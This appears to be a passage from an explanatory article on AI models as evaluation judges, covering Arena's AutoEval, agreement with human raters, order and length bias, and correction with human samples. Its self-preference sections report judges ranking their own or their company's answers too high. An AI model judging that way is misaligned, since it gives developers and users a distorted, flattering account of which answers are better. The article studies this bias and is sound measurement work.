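This takes less than an hour. The score carries an "AutoEval" label, and Arena updates it once enough people have voted.

Fractional votes work only if the predictions are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 62% chance of winning do win about 62% of the time. A new model with that chance on every prompt would score 85 points above its opponents. If Arena counted each predicted winner as a full win, the same model would win every vote and its score would have no upper limit.

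To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released later. The rank correlation between these scores and the later live scores was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval agreed with the live scores on which model was better over 90% of the time when the live scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

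That is accurate enough to draw up a shortlist, but not to rank two leading models that are 7 points apart. Errors of this size can also occur when the correlation is high. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, a correlation of 0.98 is compatible with typical errors of about 10 points.

The reward model predicts rankings much more accurately than single votes, because its random errors cancel out over many prompts. But AutoEval predicts what voters will choose, so it should reproduce their bias toward long and cheerful answers. It would probably have picked model B's letter for the treasurer despite its wrong sums. Arena also has to keep retraining the reward model, because voters' expectations change and new models differ in subtler ways than old ones.

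### How much agreement to expect

Agreement with humans is the share of comparisons in which the judge and the people make the same choice. It can't be expected to reach 100%, because people often disagree with each other. Suppose that in every comparison 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. The table shows how often two kinds of judge would agree with a randomly chosen person, and with the majority of three such people.

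| Judge | Agreement with one person | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 68% | 74% |
| A judge that always picks the more popular answer | 80% | 90% |

Even an ideal judge would disagree with the majority vote of three people in one comparison out of ten. A judge that agreed with the majority 76% of the time would be about as good as an additional person.

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an AI judge agreed with people. The researchers trained an assistant to adapt its style to each request and used an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, to judge it against a version that received style instructions instead. Three volunteers judged 96 of the single answers and 100 of the tutoring conversations. The AI judge matched their majority on about 76% of the single answers and 73% of the conversations.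 The paper doesn't report how often the volunteers agreed with one another, so it is unclear how close these figures are to the highest agreement that could be expected. The volunteers were judging which answer suited a written description of someone else's preferences, not which they preferred themselves.

The judge gave the trained assistant a win rate of 61.7% on all 499 single-answer requests, counting ties as half, while the volunteers gave it 56.3% on their sample. For the conversations, the judge gave it 55.3% and the volunteers 56.0%. The volunteers' 56.3% is based on 96 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is unclear whether the judge exaggerated the advantage.

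How closely AI judges approach the ceiling set by agreement between people depends on the question, according to studies that report both. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge deciding whether answers broke a specific rule agreed with people 86.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the correlation between judges and people was 88% of the correlation between people. On two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66%.

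The ceiling has to be measured in the same way as the judge. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.715 between an AI judge and the average of 16 experts, against 0.158 between pairs of experts. This makes the judge look over four times as consistent as an expert, but an average is easier to match than an individual, because the experts' quirks cancel out. If *r* is the correlation between pairs, one expert's correlation with the average of *n* others should be about

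*r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is 0.34 here. The judge still did better than a typical expert, but by a factor of two.

A fairer method removes one person at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more with everyone else. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) did this with 288 online participants who compared arguments. The judge matched the majority 72% of the time, but 84% of the time it agreed with the other participants at least as well as the removed person did.

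### Order, length and style

Like people, AI judges can favour an answer because of its position. The usual remedy is to judge each pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time. Shen and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. This removes the advantage of going first, but a judge that often chooses by position will produce many ties, which hide real differences.

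The order of the answers had little effect on the judges Soumik tested. On a scale where 0 means no bias, order bias never exceeded 0.04, while style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44, while GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers at −0.12. All five usually recognised when an answer was short because it had been cut off.

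One of the nine correction methods in the study raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points. Using a more expensive judge helped less. With the same method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71% agreement, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at 15 times the cost.

Newer AI judges still favor longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. Some of this effect may not be bias, since longer answers may also have been more complete.

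### When judges prefer their own answers

A model that rates its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be better. Human votes can help separate the two, because people should also prefer better answers. Arena found in September that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those responses. At that rate, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose it in 68%. Judges may detect strengths that voters miss, which could justify some of the excess, but only if each judge is especially good at detecting them in its own answers.

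*The Judge Is Not Impartial* separated bias from quality without human votes. Eight models each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients, and then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The measure of bias is

average place given by the other seven judges − place given by the answer's own model.

On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Both placings are of the same answer, so a model isn't penalized for writing well. The table shows four of the eight judges. Its third column gives the average place each judge assigned its own answer, calculated as 1 + 7(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of the other seven answers that the judge ranked below its own.

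| Judge | Own answer beats others | Own place for it | Others' place for it | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Win rates alone would be a misleading measure of how much judges favor their own answers. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose its own answers, but the other judges also ranked them highest, in second place on average. Its low bias score is weak evidence of impartiality because it could raise those answers by only one place. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers could rise further, and it ranked them near the top when other judges placed them in the middle.

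At least some of the eight AI judges must have ranked their own answers too high. They gave their own answers an average place of 3.4, but the places in any correct ranking of eight answers average 4.5. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the other judges ranked those answers, which might be wrong because those judges are AI models too.

Hiding the names does not remove this bias. On the 200 questions judged both ways, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. A tester can avoid the problem more reliably by choosing a judge from a company whose models are not in the comparison.

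Differences in how judges use a rating scale can also look like bias. GPT-5.6 Terra was a strict marker, so it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of their rivals. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier studies for assuming that models and people distribute their ratings in the same way, and propose a statistical method that allows for the difference.

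Questions with a known answer offer another way to test for self-preference, because choosing one's own correct answer over a wrong one isn't bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work relied mainly on subjective tasks, which can't show whether the preference is deserved. But a model that got a question wrong will often misjudge answers to it too, whoever wrote them. If it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, and another model's equally wrong answer 55% of the time, only the 5-point difference is self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that correcting for this could remove 89.6% of the measurement error. Some published figures for self-preference are therefore probably too high, though this problem doesn't explain a bias measured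 by comparing different judges on the same answers.

### The same answers with two judges

The choice of judge can change a study's conclusion. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) presents instructions meant to help AI companions decide when to mention something they remember about a user. Five models each replied to 80 situations twice, once with the full instructions and once with a brief set of rules, which produced 400 pairs of replies. GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 judged every pair without knowing which model or instructions had produced the replies. The net result is wins minus losses, divided by all pairs including ties.

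| Pairs | Judge | Full instructions won | Lost | Tied | Net result | Share of decisive verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | GPT-6 Pro | 146 | 85 | 169 | +15.3 points | 63% |
| All 400 | Fable 5.1 | 203 | 112 | 85 | +22.8 points | 64% |
| 80 written by GPT | GPT-6 Pro | 17 | 22 | 41 | −6.2 points | 44% |
| 80 written by GPT | Fable 5.1 | 35 | 21 | 24 | +17.5 points | 62% |

Across all the pairs, the judges differed mainly in how often they called a tie, which GPT-6 Pro did in 42% of cases and Fable in 21%. When they did choose, they favoured the full instructions almost equally often. However, they often disagreed about individual pairs, and when both picked a winner, they picked the same one only 68% of the time.

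On the pairs written by GPT, the two judges disagree about whether the instructions help. A developer who used only GPT-6 Pro as the judge might drop the instructions for that model, while one who used only Fable would probably keep them. Both replies in a pair came from the same model, so a general preference for GPT's writing would not favour either. The instructions may have made GPT's replies less like the ones GPT-6 Pro prefers. When the judges rated single replies, each also gave relatively higher ratings to its own company's model. Guo and colleagues looked for these patterns after seeing the results, and comparing two judges can't show which one disagrees with users. The researchers plan to ask people who use AI companions.

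Adding more judges may not help. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that judges can agree and still be wrong, because they can share the same mistake. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that one study found small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's. Another study it describes found that a panel of small judges from different model families matched people's judgments better than one large judge did. A panel is worth trying, but it needs to be checked against people's judgments, as a single judge does.

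### When an AI judge is good enough

AI judges are most dependable when they can check a specific criterion. The rule-checking judge in *EUDAIMONIA* nearly reached the human ceiling, and *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) reports little or no self-preference in four models when the instructions were verifiable. The treasurer could reasonably ask a judge whether each letter names the right household and explains how to pay. To check whether the floor areas are current, the judge would also need the right column. Its opinion of the letter's tone would be weak evidence of how her neighbours would take it.

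A judge can check software more thoroughly by using it. A judge that sees only the code or a screenshot of a web page may miss a button that does nothing. In November 2026 Arena described Interaction-as-a-Judge, in which a computer-using agent tries out an application before scoring it. Using these judgments to guide extra computation while a model builds an application improved its result from 55.4% to 75.5%. Training a model with a reward model that relied only on interaction raised the trained model's score by 50 Arena points, equivalent to winning about 57% of votes against the earlier version. These gains suggest that trying the application reveals faults that matter. An agent may still get through a confusing menu that would make a person give up.

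An AI judge with a modest bias towards one company's style will still pick a model that people prefer 80% of the time, but the same bias could easily reverse a preference of 52% to 48%. Most choices between frontier models are closer to the second case.

The best safeguard is to have some of the intended users judge a random sample of the same comparisons. Their votes can then correct the AI judge's result as well as test it. *AutoEval Done Right*, which describes a general statistical method and not Arena's product, combines a small set of human judgments with a large set from AI. A common form of the correction is

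corrected share = *H* + *λ* × (*J*₁ − *J*₀),

where *H* is the share of people who prefer model A in the sample, *J*₀ is the AI judge's share for A in the same sample, and *J*₁ is its share in the full set. The weight *λ* is larger when the judge follows people closely. Suppose the judge prefers A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. In a sample of 400, it prefers A in 62% and people prefer it in 54%. If the judge matches people 76% of the time, *λ* is about 0.53 and the corrected share is 53%. The judge alone would have more than tripled A's lead.

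With that level of agreement, adding the 10,000 AI verdicts makes the 400 human votes about as informative as 540. With 90% agreement, the 400 votes would be as informative as more than 1,000. When two models are close and the question is a matter of taste, it may therefore be simpler to ask another 140 people.
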